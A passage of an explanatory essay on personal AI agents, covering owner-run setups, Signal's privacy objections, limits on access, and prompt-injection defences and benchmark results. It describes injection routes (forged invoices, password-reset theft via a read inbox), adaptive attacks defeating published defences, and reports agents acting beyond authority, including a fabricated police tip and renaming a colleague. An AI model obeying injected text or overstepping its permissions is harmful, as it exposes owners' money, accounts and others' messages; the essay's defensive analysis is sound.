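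The objection is more convincing against removing a capability than against limiting it, because a limit can leave the owner with nearly all of the convenience. Suppose the harness lets the agent pay up to $300 to any account the owner has paid before, and holds every other payment for the owner's approval. A $240 payment to the regular plumber then goes through while the owner is asleep, and a payment to a changed account number waits until morning.

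Such rules suit payments much better than conversation because account numbers and amounts are exact. If the agent answers the plumber's question about why nobody was home on Tuesday, no list or limit can easily determine whether the reply reveals too much. "Don't share anything sensitive" is a reasonable instruction to a person, but current policy languages can't express it precisely. Designs such as CaMeL, which runs a model's plan through a separate program that enforces a policy, are meant to preserve more of an agent's usefulness within firm limits.

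With a hosted agent, the vendor largely writes the policy and runs the monitor. It has little reason to write a rule against, for example, recommending plumbers who pay it a commission.

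## The view that owners should run their own agents

Some researchers want owners to choose the model, run the harness and hold the credentials themselves, because owners, unlike vendors, would have every reason to forbid paid recommendations.

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) describes two directions personal agents could take. A platform agent serves a company that stands between people and what they want online, as Google does in search and Amazon does in shopping, or one that hopes to, like OpenAI. An agent advocate acts only for its owner and runs on the owner's hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

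The difference is a bit like that between a lawyer, who represents one side, and a marketplace, which deals with both, takes a cut and decides how they can meet. eBay, for instance, blocks attempts to swap contact details. People can sometimes get around such restrictions, as when a guest who liked an Airbnb books a second stay directly with the host. But someone who leaves the search for a plumber to an agent may never hear of the other plumbers. Kapoor and colleagues also expect such agents to be hard to leave, because one that has spent years learning a person's habits will serve them better than a new one.

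The paper predates Muse and dots, and the companies behind both fit its description. This supports its forecast about who would build the first popular agents, but it doesn't show that those agents steer their owners. The paper's evidence for that claim is the record of search engines, shops and social networks.

### What open weights can guarantee

A small company could build an agent advocate on a model rented from OpenAI or Anthropic. Kapoor and colleagues consider this too fragile, because the vendor might change its strategy. They think open weights are probably essential to protect against such a change and to give owners "real guarantees" that the agent is acting only for them.

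The protection against a reversal is easy to defend, since no company can alter or take away weights that the owner has already downloaded.

The guarantee of loyalty is harder to defend. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell just by reading them whom the model favours or whether its developer trained a backdoor into it. Open weights let outsiders test the exact model the owner runs, while with a hosted model they can't be sure they are testing the same one. But Kapoor and colleagues concede that ensuring an agent's loyalty is "far from solved". A model may, wherever it runs, misread its owner's instructions or follow them in a way the owner would hate.

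The supply of open models also depends partly on platform companies. Meta, Google and Alibaba publish some of the best, and Kapoor and colleagues expect licences to prohibit agents that draw revenue away from the companies' own platforms. Chinese developers must also follow their government's rules. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask democracies to fund public models. They also call for affordable computing power because, in 2025, they expected on-device models to remain too weak for this work for some time.

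### Dealing with everyone else's agents

Even an agent that is loyal to its owner has to deal with strangers, such as an agent the plumber might use to send the invoice and answer questions about it. Kapoor and colleagues propose three pieces of shared infrastructure for such dealings.

Each agent would carry a certificate that describes its tools and the actions it can take, and links it to an accountable person or company. These certificates, called credentials in the proposal, identify an agent but don't unlock an account. Open protocols would let agents from different makers communicate without a platform in between, and an owner could refuse to deal with any agent that had no certificate. Transactions would pass through clearinghouses, probably on independent servers, which would watch for fraud, collusion and prompt injection between agents and offer some recourse when things went wrong.

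This might help with the ordinary forged invoice, which the other defences handle badly. If the plumber's certificate named a bank account, a clearinghouse could hold a payment addressed to a different one. But somebody has to run the clearinghouse, and it would handle many people's transactions. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect it to become a new platform, because platforms get their power by bundling several functions and a clearinghouse would have only one. That may be too hopeful, since a company that every payment must pass through could gain a lot of power from that function alone.

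They also want competition regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents that the platforms don't control. An owner can't get any of this by buying a laptop, so running one's own agent would still depend on public institutions.

### Deciding on the device

In *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), from the University of Science and Technology of China and Huawei, propose dividing work between the owner's device and the cloud. They worry less about obviously bad advice than about small choices. A platform's agent might leave out one plumber, list a partner first and pick the payment method most profitable for the platform. Each choice looks reasonable, but together they favour the platform. They think a more capable model wouldn't help, because it would serve the platform's goals more effectively.

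In Zhang and colleagues' design, an agent on the device reads the owner's calendar, messages and location, and reduces them to a short request, such as a boiler repair on Tuesday afternoon for under $250. A cloud service returns candidates with reasons for each. The device then checks them against private limits it never sent, reorders them by the owner's preferences, and asks for confirmation before a sensitive step. Zhang and colleagues call a purely on-device solution insufficient because plumbers' free hours and prices aren't on the owner's phone.

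Running the agent on the owner's device helps protect privacy, since a service can learn that someone needs a plumber on Tuesday without learning about their clinic appointment. It does less to stop the service from steering the owner's choices. If the service returns only plumbers who pay it, the device can choose only among them unless it can also ask a competitor.

Zhang and colleagues recognise a similar problem on the device itself, where whoever ships the agent sets its defaults and could become the next gatekeeper. Huawei, as a phone maker, would be well placed to become one. Zhang and colleagues want owners to be able to inspect and override the agent's preferences, and to take its memory to another provider.

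### Buterin's laptop

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has built a setup of this kind for himself. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026), he says he fears that people will get used to "feeding your entire life to cloud-based AI" just when encrypted messaging has become normal. He also harshly criticizes much of the open-source community for being careless about security, so he doesn't think that installing OpenClaw at home solves the problem.

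He uses Qwen3.5 35B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about 35 billion parameters. It runs on a laptop with a powerful Nvidia graphics chip and 24 GB of graphics memory, and produces about 90 tokens a second. The prompts never leave the machine, so no model vendor can keep or sell their contents. The operating system, NixOS, defines the whole installation in a configuration file, so he can return to an earlier version if a change breaks something.

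The harness is pi, a small program that OpenClaw is also built on. Buterin gave it a skill for searching the web, and a folder containing all of Wikipedia and various technical manuals. The folder is partly a privacy measure, because it lets the agent answer some questions offline without revealing anything to a search engine. Buterin hasn't yet hidden where the remaining searches come from, though he thinks someone should build a tool to do so.

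He does most of his work with models inside a sandbox. He opens a folder and types a short command, and any program he then starts can see only that folder and whatever else he has allowed. He can also control which other services on the computer the program may contact. An agent that misunderstands a task, or that a malicious web page has taken over, therefore can't access the rest of his files.

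For mail and the messaging app Signal, Buterin wrote a separate background program, or daemon. Without his approval, it can only read his messages and send messages to him. If the agent tries to message anyone else, a window shows him the message and waits for him to confirm. This mainly defends against injected text that makes the agent send scams to his contacts or private information to a stranger. The post includes a joke example of such text, a sentence instructing any language model that reads it to give away its owner's cryptocurrency.

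The daemon would stop the agent from telling the plumber about the clinic appointment if Buterin read the message before confirming it. But an agent that can read mail and search the web could put the appointment into a search query. To prevent this, Buterin suggests a possible extension in which only models without internet access can see private messages.

For risky actions in general, he proposes requiring both the human and the model to agree, with a delay or extra effort before the human can overrule the model. He hopes that the two make different mistakes. When he asked his agent to send an obvious scam email as a test, the model refused the first time and told him to reconsider the second time. The daemon enforces only the human's approval, and the model's approval offers little protection after a successful injection. The remaining safeguard is the confirmation window, but most of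 the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command when they saw one.

Buterin advises developers building similar daemons for Ethereum wallets to cap payments, and thinks it reasonable to let an agent spend up to $100 a day without confirmation. The plumber's $240 payment would then need the owner's confirmation. A hijacked agent could lose at most $100 a day, though this could still add up to $3,000 over a month if nobody checked. He adds that wallets should limit the number of transactions, their amounts and the data attached to them, since an agent could otherwise leak private information through the payments.

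He warns readers not to copy his tools and assume they are secure, and presents the post as a starting point, "not as a description of a finished product". The warning is fair because he reports no systematic attacks on the setup, and its only known user is an expert who designed it around his own habits.

### What the hardware costs

Buterin admits that his laptops are expensive. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI priced a top gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, at under $2,500, not including the rest of the computer. The newsletter writer figue estimates in *Conversations-32* that matching a Claude subscription that costs $2,400 a year would take about $250,000 of hardware. Spread over five years, the hardware would cost roughly twenty times as much as the subscription, before electricity and maintenance.

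The two figures are so far apart because the lower one is the price of a card that runs a fairly small model for one person, while the higher one is the cost of matching one of the most generous hosted plans. The higher figure is only one newsletter's estimate, but it suggests that owners can't sensibly buy the best hosted performance for use at home. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who wants help with bills and appointments, though it is still a lot to pay for that.

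Buterin suggests that people who can't afford such a machine should buy one with friends and connect to it remotely. That divides the cost, but the friend who administers the computer could access everyone's mail.

### How far home models lag behind

Buterin's local model wrote a simple game on the first attempt. But it gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km, when the correct figure is 2,768 km. It also failed repeatedly on a difficult piece of cryptographic code, and he eventually gave the problem to Claude, which solved it at once. He concludes that local models can summarise, translate and transcribe well, but are far from good enough for many of the tasks he cares about most.

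Buterin's experience dates from April 2026, and small models have improved considerably since then. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* gives Qwen3.6 35B, the next version of his model, 261 points on its general capability index, and gives Qwen 3.8 27B, which came out in August, 303. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, notes that on an older index the new model tied with GPT-5.6 Luna, a hosted OpenAI model, and came within a point of an open model with 28 times as many parameters. Luna is a good hosted model but not the best one, since it is older than GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots at launch.

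Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers often tune small models for particular tests, so the delay in ordinary use may be longer. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models of any size four months behind the best closed ones, but most of those open-weight models are much too big for a home computer.

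Defenders of local models reply that the same computer keeps getting more useful. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* calculates that the score of the best open model for one 128 GB MacBook Pro rose by a factor of 4.7 in two years. It calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but scoring 40 on an index instead of 20 doesn't make a model twice as intelligent. The improvement is still large. If an agent needs only a fixed level of skill to match an invoice to a calendar entry, it doesn't matter that hosted models keep improving. Georgi Gerganov, who maintains popular software for running models locally, says in a comment reposted by Willison (2026) that he uses a local 27-billion-parameter model almost daily for "small mundane tasks".

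It would be easy to overstate this reply, though, because a personal agent's mistakes cost more than a bad summary does.

 Paying the wrong plumber is worse than misdescribing the right one, and small models may also be easier to manipulate.

Speed also matters when the owner is waiting for the agent, though less when it works overnight. Artificial Analysis lists Qwen3.6 35B as using only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, which makes it fast for its size. Qwen 3.8 27B uses all of its parameters, so it would probably run much more slowly on Buterin's laptop, and he finds anything under 50 tokens a second annoying. Qwen 3.8 27B also produces a lot of text before it answers, according to Willison (2026), *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*.

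Because local models are weaker, Buterin suggests keeping one in charge and letting it consult a stronger remote model when necessary. The local model would first remove private details from the question, and other software would hide who was asking. Much of this is still a proposal. It also relies on the weaker model to detect when it needs help and which details would identify its owner.

### Who does the maintenance

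The owner has to keep all these parts working together. Buterin, an experienced programmer, still found that one popular program couldn't fit his model onto the graphics chip, another clashed with his sandbox, and his AMD laptop had more bugs than the Nvidia one. He also wrote his own messaging daemon, and most owners would have given up well before that point.

Security updates are the more serious chore, and owners may have less time to install them than they used to. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an October 2026 study gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Much of the software in a home setup is also open source, so attackers could probably study its fixes the same way. Home users normally wait for the next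 release and would be exposed until then.

Buterin thinks AI will eventually lighten this work. A model could write a small program that does only what its owner needs, in place of a large library that has many more places for bugs. The owner would have less to update, and attackers would have no public fix to study. But nobody else would be using the program, so nobody else would find its flaws.

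Kapoor and colleagues have a more practical answer. They assume that few people will build their own agents, and expect small companies to do it for them with open models. The owner then has a vendor again, and they admit that the profit motive could lead such a company to act against its customers too. But an owner who keeps the weights, files and credentials can replace that company, which is much harder with Muse or a dot. The owner would first have to notice that the company was acting against them.

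## The view that agents should not yet have broad access

Owners who doubt they would notice a disloyal agent can limit its access from the start. Some privacy and security specialists recommend this for now, whoever runs the agent. Most of them would let an agent compare boiler prices. They would not give it access to mail or money, or let it sign in or act in the owner's name. Moving the agent to a home computer doesn't fully resolve their concern, which is mainly about how much a single program can reach.

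### Reading messages after decryption

The messaging app Signal uses end-to-end encryption, which scrambles each message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it, and Signal itself can't read it. But the recipient's device has to display the message as ordinary text, and an agent that can read the screen can read it too. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, and its vice-president for strategy, Udbhav Tiwari, argued in their December 2025 talk *AI Agent, AI Spy* that such an agent makes the encryption effectively useless without having to break it.

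Muse has already done something like this. The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Muse reached Signal messages on a Mac and an Android phone by bypassing Meta's official tool for connecting apps. On the Mac, it used permissions granted during its initial setup, including one Apple designed for people with disabilities. It opened Signal, took screenshots of chats, extracted the text and reproduced the messages in its own app. Apple then closed that route, but introduced new permissions for agents that offer similar access with more warnings.

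Meta replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. That is a fair point about users' own consent, although someone who lets an agent see the screen may not be thinking of their Signal messages. It doesn't address the consent of the people who sent those messages, who gave no permission.

The recipient of an encrypted message could always screenshot or forward it, but an agent can copy messages routinely, without anyone deciding to copy a particular one. Suppose the owner told a sister about the clinic appointment on Signal to keep it private. An agent checking who was home on Tuesday might read that chat and send the text to a vendor's server. An attacker who can't break the encryption could also try to manipulate the agent. The Star's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026) reports Whittaker's warning that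 anyone who hijacks the agent's context could reach the data behind it.

### A record of a life in one place

Whittaker's usual example of a simple job is booking a restaurant. In Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025), she says an agent needs its owner's calendar, credit card, browser, contacts and messages to book a table and tell the owner's friends. All this information already exists somewhere, but the agent brings it together.

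Tiwari's example of the danger is Recall, a Microsoft feature that takes a screenshot of a Windows PC every few seconds and stores the text in a searchable database. A user can ask for the Korean restaurant that Alice mentioned, and Recall will find it. Tiwari said in the talk that one table in the database holds the text from the screenshots, which could include decrypted messages, and another records how long the user spends in each app. There was also an empty table, apparently meant for sorting everything into topics such as medical, financial and travel. Signal said that Recall could store disappearing messages indefinitely, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats*.

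Recall does this on the user's own computer, so an owner who runs an agent at home could create a similar record. After protests, Microsoft postponed the launch, made Recall optional and put the database behind a fingerprint or face check. Tiwari accepts that this helps if a thief takes a switched-off laptop, but says malware can still copy the record fairly easily once the user has logged in.

According to Antena 3's *Marele pericol al agenților AI din telefoane*, Tiwari also warns that governments could demand the data agents collect, which would be easier than breaking encryption or planting malware. The danger is greater with hosted agents, because a government can order one company to hand over many people's data.

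Many people have long lived with the risk of keeping years of bills, bookings and medical letters in their mailboxes. The argument is therefore most convincing for things they deliberately kept out of their mail, such as disappearing messages.

### "You're always in control"

OpenAI made this promise when it launched ChatGPT agent, an earlier product than dots. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* found that much of the control was work for the user. Users had to decide which accounts to connect and what to tell the agent. They could delete browsing data, log out of websites and ask ChatGPT what it remembered about them. Privacy International also thinks OpenAI should ask users on personal plans before training on their data, instead of leaving them to opt out.

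The group also described OpenAI's safeguards. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine and asked for confirmation before consequential actions. OpenAI said it didn't collect or store what users typed when they took over the agent's browser. But OpenAI left users to weigh the remaining risks, and Privacy International asked what would happen to data belonging to users' families and employers.

This analysis relies on OpenAI's own explanations, so it is good evidence of who has to do the work, but not evidence that anyone lost control of their data. Later products haven't always given owners more control. For example, owners of dots couldn't delete individual memories at launch, though OpenAI had already told ChatGPT users that they could delete theirs.

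Whittaker thinks changing the settings won't solve the underlying problem. An agent is useful because it acts without asking at every step, and planning a trip from Paris to Berlin could involve hundreds of requests to other services. An owner who agrees to the trip can't have meaningfully agreed to each request. She compares this to letting five men in to fix the plumbing on condition that they get copies of the keys and can let in anyone they want. The comparison fits an agent with access to everything better than one that can open only the mailbox, but Whittaker says the more limited agent is no longer the general-purpose butler that companies advertise.

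She has given different answers about whether better engineering could solve this. In the July 2025 Digital Watch interview, she called her objection "an implementation concern". Five months later, she said that the privacy and security problems were fundamental to agents as companies now build them. If her later answer is right, agents may not be ready for broad access for a long time.

### What specialists would delegate

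The people CBS News interviewed in October 2026 mostly distinguished between gathering information and acting on it. Lynette Owens would let an agent compare deals but not make a purchase or use her credit card. Wood, the attorney, advises people to shop "with the card in your hands". Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, would also limit the information agents can access. He would love help with administrative tasks but doesn't trust commercial agents with his email, bank details or health records.

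Matt Fredrikson, a computer engineering expert at Carnegie Mellon who founded the security company Gray Swan AI, gives his agents a fair amount of autonomy. But he watches them closely with tools his company builds, which most owners don't have. He suggests that other owners ask their agent for a plain-language summary of its actions. The summary could reveal a mistake, but an agent manipulated by an attacker could write a misleading one.

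Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School wouldn't trust an agent with personal information that she wouldn't trust another person to handle. She adds that agents lack the guilt that helps stop people from betraying a confidence.

The most enthusiastic was Chris Franco, who runs a marketing firm. He lets agents search his Gmail for receipts, and in ten minutes one found several subscriptions he wasn't using. Even he wouldn't give an agent full control of his life, and nobody recommended giving one unsupervised access to everything. These are personal judgements, some from people who sell security products, but they show that the practical disagreement is mostly about whether agents should read mail.

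Identity came up less often, although an agent acting in someone's name can do damage without spending money. Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access* reports that agents Anthropic was testing took unauthorised actions on government websites and sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated tip about an unsolved homicide. A false tip might be harder for an owner to undo than a duplicate payment.

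### The inbox as a route to other accounts

Rishi Bhargava, a co-founder of the identity-security company Descope, told Tom's Guide that giving an agent access to email is practically giving it "the keys to your digital life". He was thinking of password resets. When someone who has forgotten a password enters their email address on the login page, the website emails a link or code, then treats whoever has it as the account's owner.

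An attacker who knows the owner's email address can also request a password reset. Normally this achieves nothing, because the message goes to the owner's inbox. But if an agent reads that inbox and the attacker can manipulate it into passing on the link or code, the attacker can set a new password and lock the owner out. An owner who connected the mailbox so the agent could find the plumber's invoice may therefore have exposed a shopping account that the agent was never supposed to access.

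Permission to read mail is enough for this if the agent has any way to send information out. OpenAI's rule that a dot must ask before changing a password might not help, because the attacker would change it, not the dot.

Bhargava's company has a commercial interest in the problem, but anyone who has reset a password can check the basic mechanism. Accounts that also require a physical key or a code from the owner's phone are harder to take over, and banks often ask for more than an emailed link. An owner can also reduce the risk by registering a separate recovery address that the agent can't read, while still letting the agent help with invoices.

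### Errors that multiply

Even without an attacker, a long task gives an agent many chances to make a mistake. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 95% reliability per step, an agent completes ten steps without error about 60% of the time, and thirty steps about 21% of the time.

Whittaker used the thirty-step figure in the talk and called 95% reliability per step a generous assumption. She also said that current agents would fail 96 times out of 100, which fits 90% per step, not 95%. At 95%, all three tool calls in the invoice job would succeed about 86% of the time, so roughly one bill in seven would go wrong.

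This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent never recovers from an error. Current agents break both assumptions.

Errors are likely to cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose an agent is 99% reliable per step on half of its tasks and 91% reliable on the others. Its average is still 95%, but it would complete about 40% of its thirty-step tasks without an error, nearly twice as many as the simple formula predicts.

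Agents can also notice and repair mistakes, for example by retrying a failed search. If an agent with a 95% success rate per step repaired half of its errors before they did harm, it would complete thirty steps successfully 47% of the time. If it repaired nine in ten, it would succeed 86% of the time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July probably recovered from many failed steps. There is little public evidence of how often Muse or a dot does so in ordinary use.

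An agent can also do harm when it tries to work around a problem. Whittaker described a Carnegie Mellon benchmark of simulated office work on which the best models failed about 70% of the time. That figure predates the models behind dots and Muse, so it is weak evidence of how often they fail. In one of the failures, an agent couldn't find the employee it was supposed to message, so it tried to rename a different employee to match. A personal agent that couldn't find the plumber among its owner's saved payees might likewise rename another payee and pay the wrong person.

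An agent can repeat a search, but it can't easily reverse a payment and can't take back a private message at all. The argument that errors compound is therefore a better reason to stop agents from making payments and sending messages than to deny them all access.

### Whether refusing protects anyone

The popularity of Muse and OpenClaw suggests that many people have already granted this access. Franco adds that people have given personal data to advertising platforms for twenty years and received only better-targeted advertising in return. If most people will give agents access anyway, advice to refuse protects only those who follow it.

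Avoiding agents may not fully protect a person. A chat appears on every participant's screen, so one person's assistant can expose the whole conversation, as It's FOSS's *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri* points out. The owner's agent could read messages from the owner's sister even if she avoids agents entirely.

Signal is changing its defaults so that protection doesn't depend on each person refusing access. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, announced that the app would block screenshots on iOS 27 unless the user chose otherwise, and on Android when it detected an assistant trying to read the screen. Klosowski (2026), writing for the digital-rights group EFF in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, welcomed the change because users only have to update the app.

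Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete. It doesn't cover Macs, and it can't stop an agent from reading files already on a device. It also makes ordinary screenshots less convenient, and Tiwari said that Signal's similar block on Windows causes serious difficulties for disabled people who use screen readers. Apple has added a list of apps that Siri may not read, but users have to add each app themselves.

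Signal therefore wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers a simple way to keep agents out of their apps. In the talk, Whittaker went further and proposed that agents should be able to inspect an app only if its developers had explicitly agreed. That would protect users of a clinic's app even if its developers had never heard of Recall. Signal noticed Recall partly because it was already watching for such features.

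But the same rule would restrict an agent that the owner runs at home and trusts. It could stop Buterin's daemon from reading his own Signal messages, and let a shop block an agent that compares its prices with a competitor's. Whittaker herself notes that Spotify has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents from its data. Limiting the rule to sensitive apps such as messengers, banks and health services would avoid much of this problem, but someone would have to decide which apps qualify.

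## Can training make manipulation rare enough?

The four views would differ less if planted instructions almost never worked. Owners would have less need for a separate program to check payments, and privacy would be the main reason to keep agents out of the mailbox. The email that fooled ChatGPT in half of OpenAI's tests dates from 2025, and vendors have since trained their models much more heavily against such attacks.

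### How a model learns to resist

Training starts with a ranking of sources. The developer's rules come first and the owner's requests second, while text from an email or a web page has no authority of its own. Developers show the model conversations in which these sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. With the plumber's invoice, they would reward it for paying the bill and ignoring the line about last month's bank statements.

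The ranking is easiest to apply when a user openly tries to override the developer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of such direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's tests. Attacks that came through emails, files or web pages succeeded 3.77% of the time. One likely reason is that an agent has to act on part of what it reads, such as an invoice, so it can't ignore the whole document.

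Developers also train models against automated attackers, as OpenAI did for Atlas. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained through self-play, in which it earns rewards for successful injections while the target model learns to resist them.

A larger supply of attacks doesn't guarantee better training, though. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model small enough for an ordinary laptop. Researchers collected 7,132 successful attacks with one tool and 4,282 with another, and retrained a copy of the model on each collection. They tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks where simple attacks had already worked. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other copy on 11. The researchers think the tools had mostly reworded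 a few tricks, such as telling the agent that its task was already finished. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups.

The researchers then rewarded their attacker for finding new techniques, and trained the agent to check each action against the user's request. Attackers who could rewrite their injections about 250 times now succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. The agent also completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks than before, so it hadn't become safer just by giving up on tasks.

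Vendors add classifiers to catch attacks that training doesn't prevent. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's report on its tests of the model) describes two layers. Probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both layers.

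Classifiers can block the owner's task along with the attack. Discarding a plumber's invoice protects the agent from any instructions hidden in it, but also prevents the agent from paying the plumber. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, a filter called PromptGuard discarded every document it flagged, and under one attack the agent finished only 16.19% of its real tasks.

### Twelve defences that looked strong

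Most published defences came with impressive test results. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve of them again with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or tunes against the particular defence. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so they had no obvious reason to make models look weak. They grouped the defences into four types:

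- Prompting defences add or rearrange text, for example by repeating the owner's request after the email. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks, succeeded against two of these as little as 1% of the time. An adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.
- Training defences teach the model to resist known attacks. The success rate against Meta's SecAlign rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with an adaptive one.
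- Filters are separate classifiers. The adaptive attack beat three of the four, including PromptGuard, more than 90% of the time, and the other 71% of the time.
- Secret-knowledge defences depend on a check that the attacker can't see. One of them, MELON, runs the agent again on a harmless task and looks for tool calls that occur both times, which suggests that the outside text caused them. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked.

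Two of the twelve mainly defend against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden material out of a model, so they matter less to the owner of an agent.

Nasr and colleagues used gradient attacks, which use a model's internal calculations to decide which words to change. They also trained an attacking model with reinforcement learning, and used automated search to generate many variations and develop the best ones. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition. On a selected group of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded in every scenario.

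The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attack programs with little computing power, whereas a real attacker will try something else when an old attack fails. Developers had often built their defences around examples like those in the tests, so a score near zero mainly showed that a defence could recognise attacks it was designed for.

A criminal who emails a Muse user wouldn't have all the advantages these researchers had. They had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked filters, their program could use the filter's confidence score to improve its next attempt. They also tested mainly academic defences. They accept, based on earlier work on image recognition, that training can bring real robustness if the attacks keep adapting while the model trains, at least against attacks of the same kind. OpenAI's self-play is closer to this than to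 the training methods they broke. Their results are a good reason to distrust scores of zero on fixed tests, but they don't show that the newer training fails.

### Results from 2026

People attacked commercial models in a three-week competition run by Gray Swan, the security company that Fredrikson co-founded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They could adjust their attacks after seeing an agent's response. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

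Unlike most real attackers, the participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. However, the scoring left out many harmful results, because an attack usually counted only if the agent hid it from the user. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in about 1% to 3% of attempts. An owner would prefer an agent that admits to a wrong payment, but the money may already be gone.

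Newer models do much better. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, attackers given 200 attempts to manipulate Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards on. In July, Anthropic reported that a similar attack on Opus 5 succeeded in only one of 14 scenarios. The attackers and scenarios may have changed between the two tests, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

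Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested models with attacks that succeeded in Gray Swan's competitions. With 15 attempts and no extra safeguards, such attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on, and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had measured Sol at 20.0% on a smaller collection of attacks. Because the companies' tests differ, the scores for Astra and Opus 5 don't show which model an owner should trust more.

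Models can even rank differently on OpenAI's own tests than under Gray Swan's attacks. According to TechRepublic, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 2.94% of OpenAI's indirect tests, slightly less often than Sol. But when Anthropic ran the Gray Swan attacks, Luna failed 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts, more than twice as often as Sol.

More recent results come from Gray Swan's public tracker, which launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, failing 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, while Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a failure rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* takes its attacks from public competitions and keeps its test items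 private so developers can't train on them.

The table gives the figures for Opus 5 with extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Adaptive attack? | Extra safeguards | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding (Anthropic) | 200 per scenario | Tuned on earlier models | Off; on | 13 of 40 scenarios; 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer screen (Anthropic) | 200 per scenario | Yes | Off; on | 1 of 14 scenarios; 1 of 14 |
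| Opus 5, browser (Anthropic) | 10 per scenario | Yes, according to Anthropic | Off; on | 11 of 129 scenarios; 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, mixed tasks (Anthropic) | 15 | No, saved attacks | Off | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, mixed tasks (OpenAI) | 15 | No, saved attacks | On | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, tracker (iAfrica) | 15 | No, saved attacks | Not given | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, tracker (Fakti.bg) | 15 | No, saved attacks | Not given | 64.7% |
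| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, tracker (iAfrica) | 15 | No, saved attacks | Not given | 94.3% |

The browser result received the most attention, including a hopeful article in The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, but even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of an agent's work, a score of zero would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3%. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that auto mode also had a perfect score, 0.00%, in a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent, but an outside researcher's attack later succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

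Owners also can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to manipulate. Without safeguards, the powerful Claude Mythos 5 failed in 29.7% of browser attempts, while the smaller Sonnet 5 failed in 0.93%. Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's family and training mattered more for resistance than its general capability.

### How small rates add up

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

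Real attempts often aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

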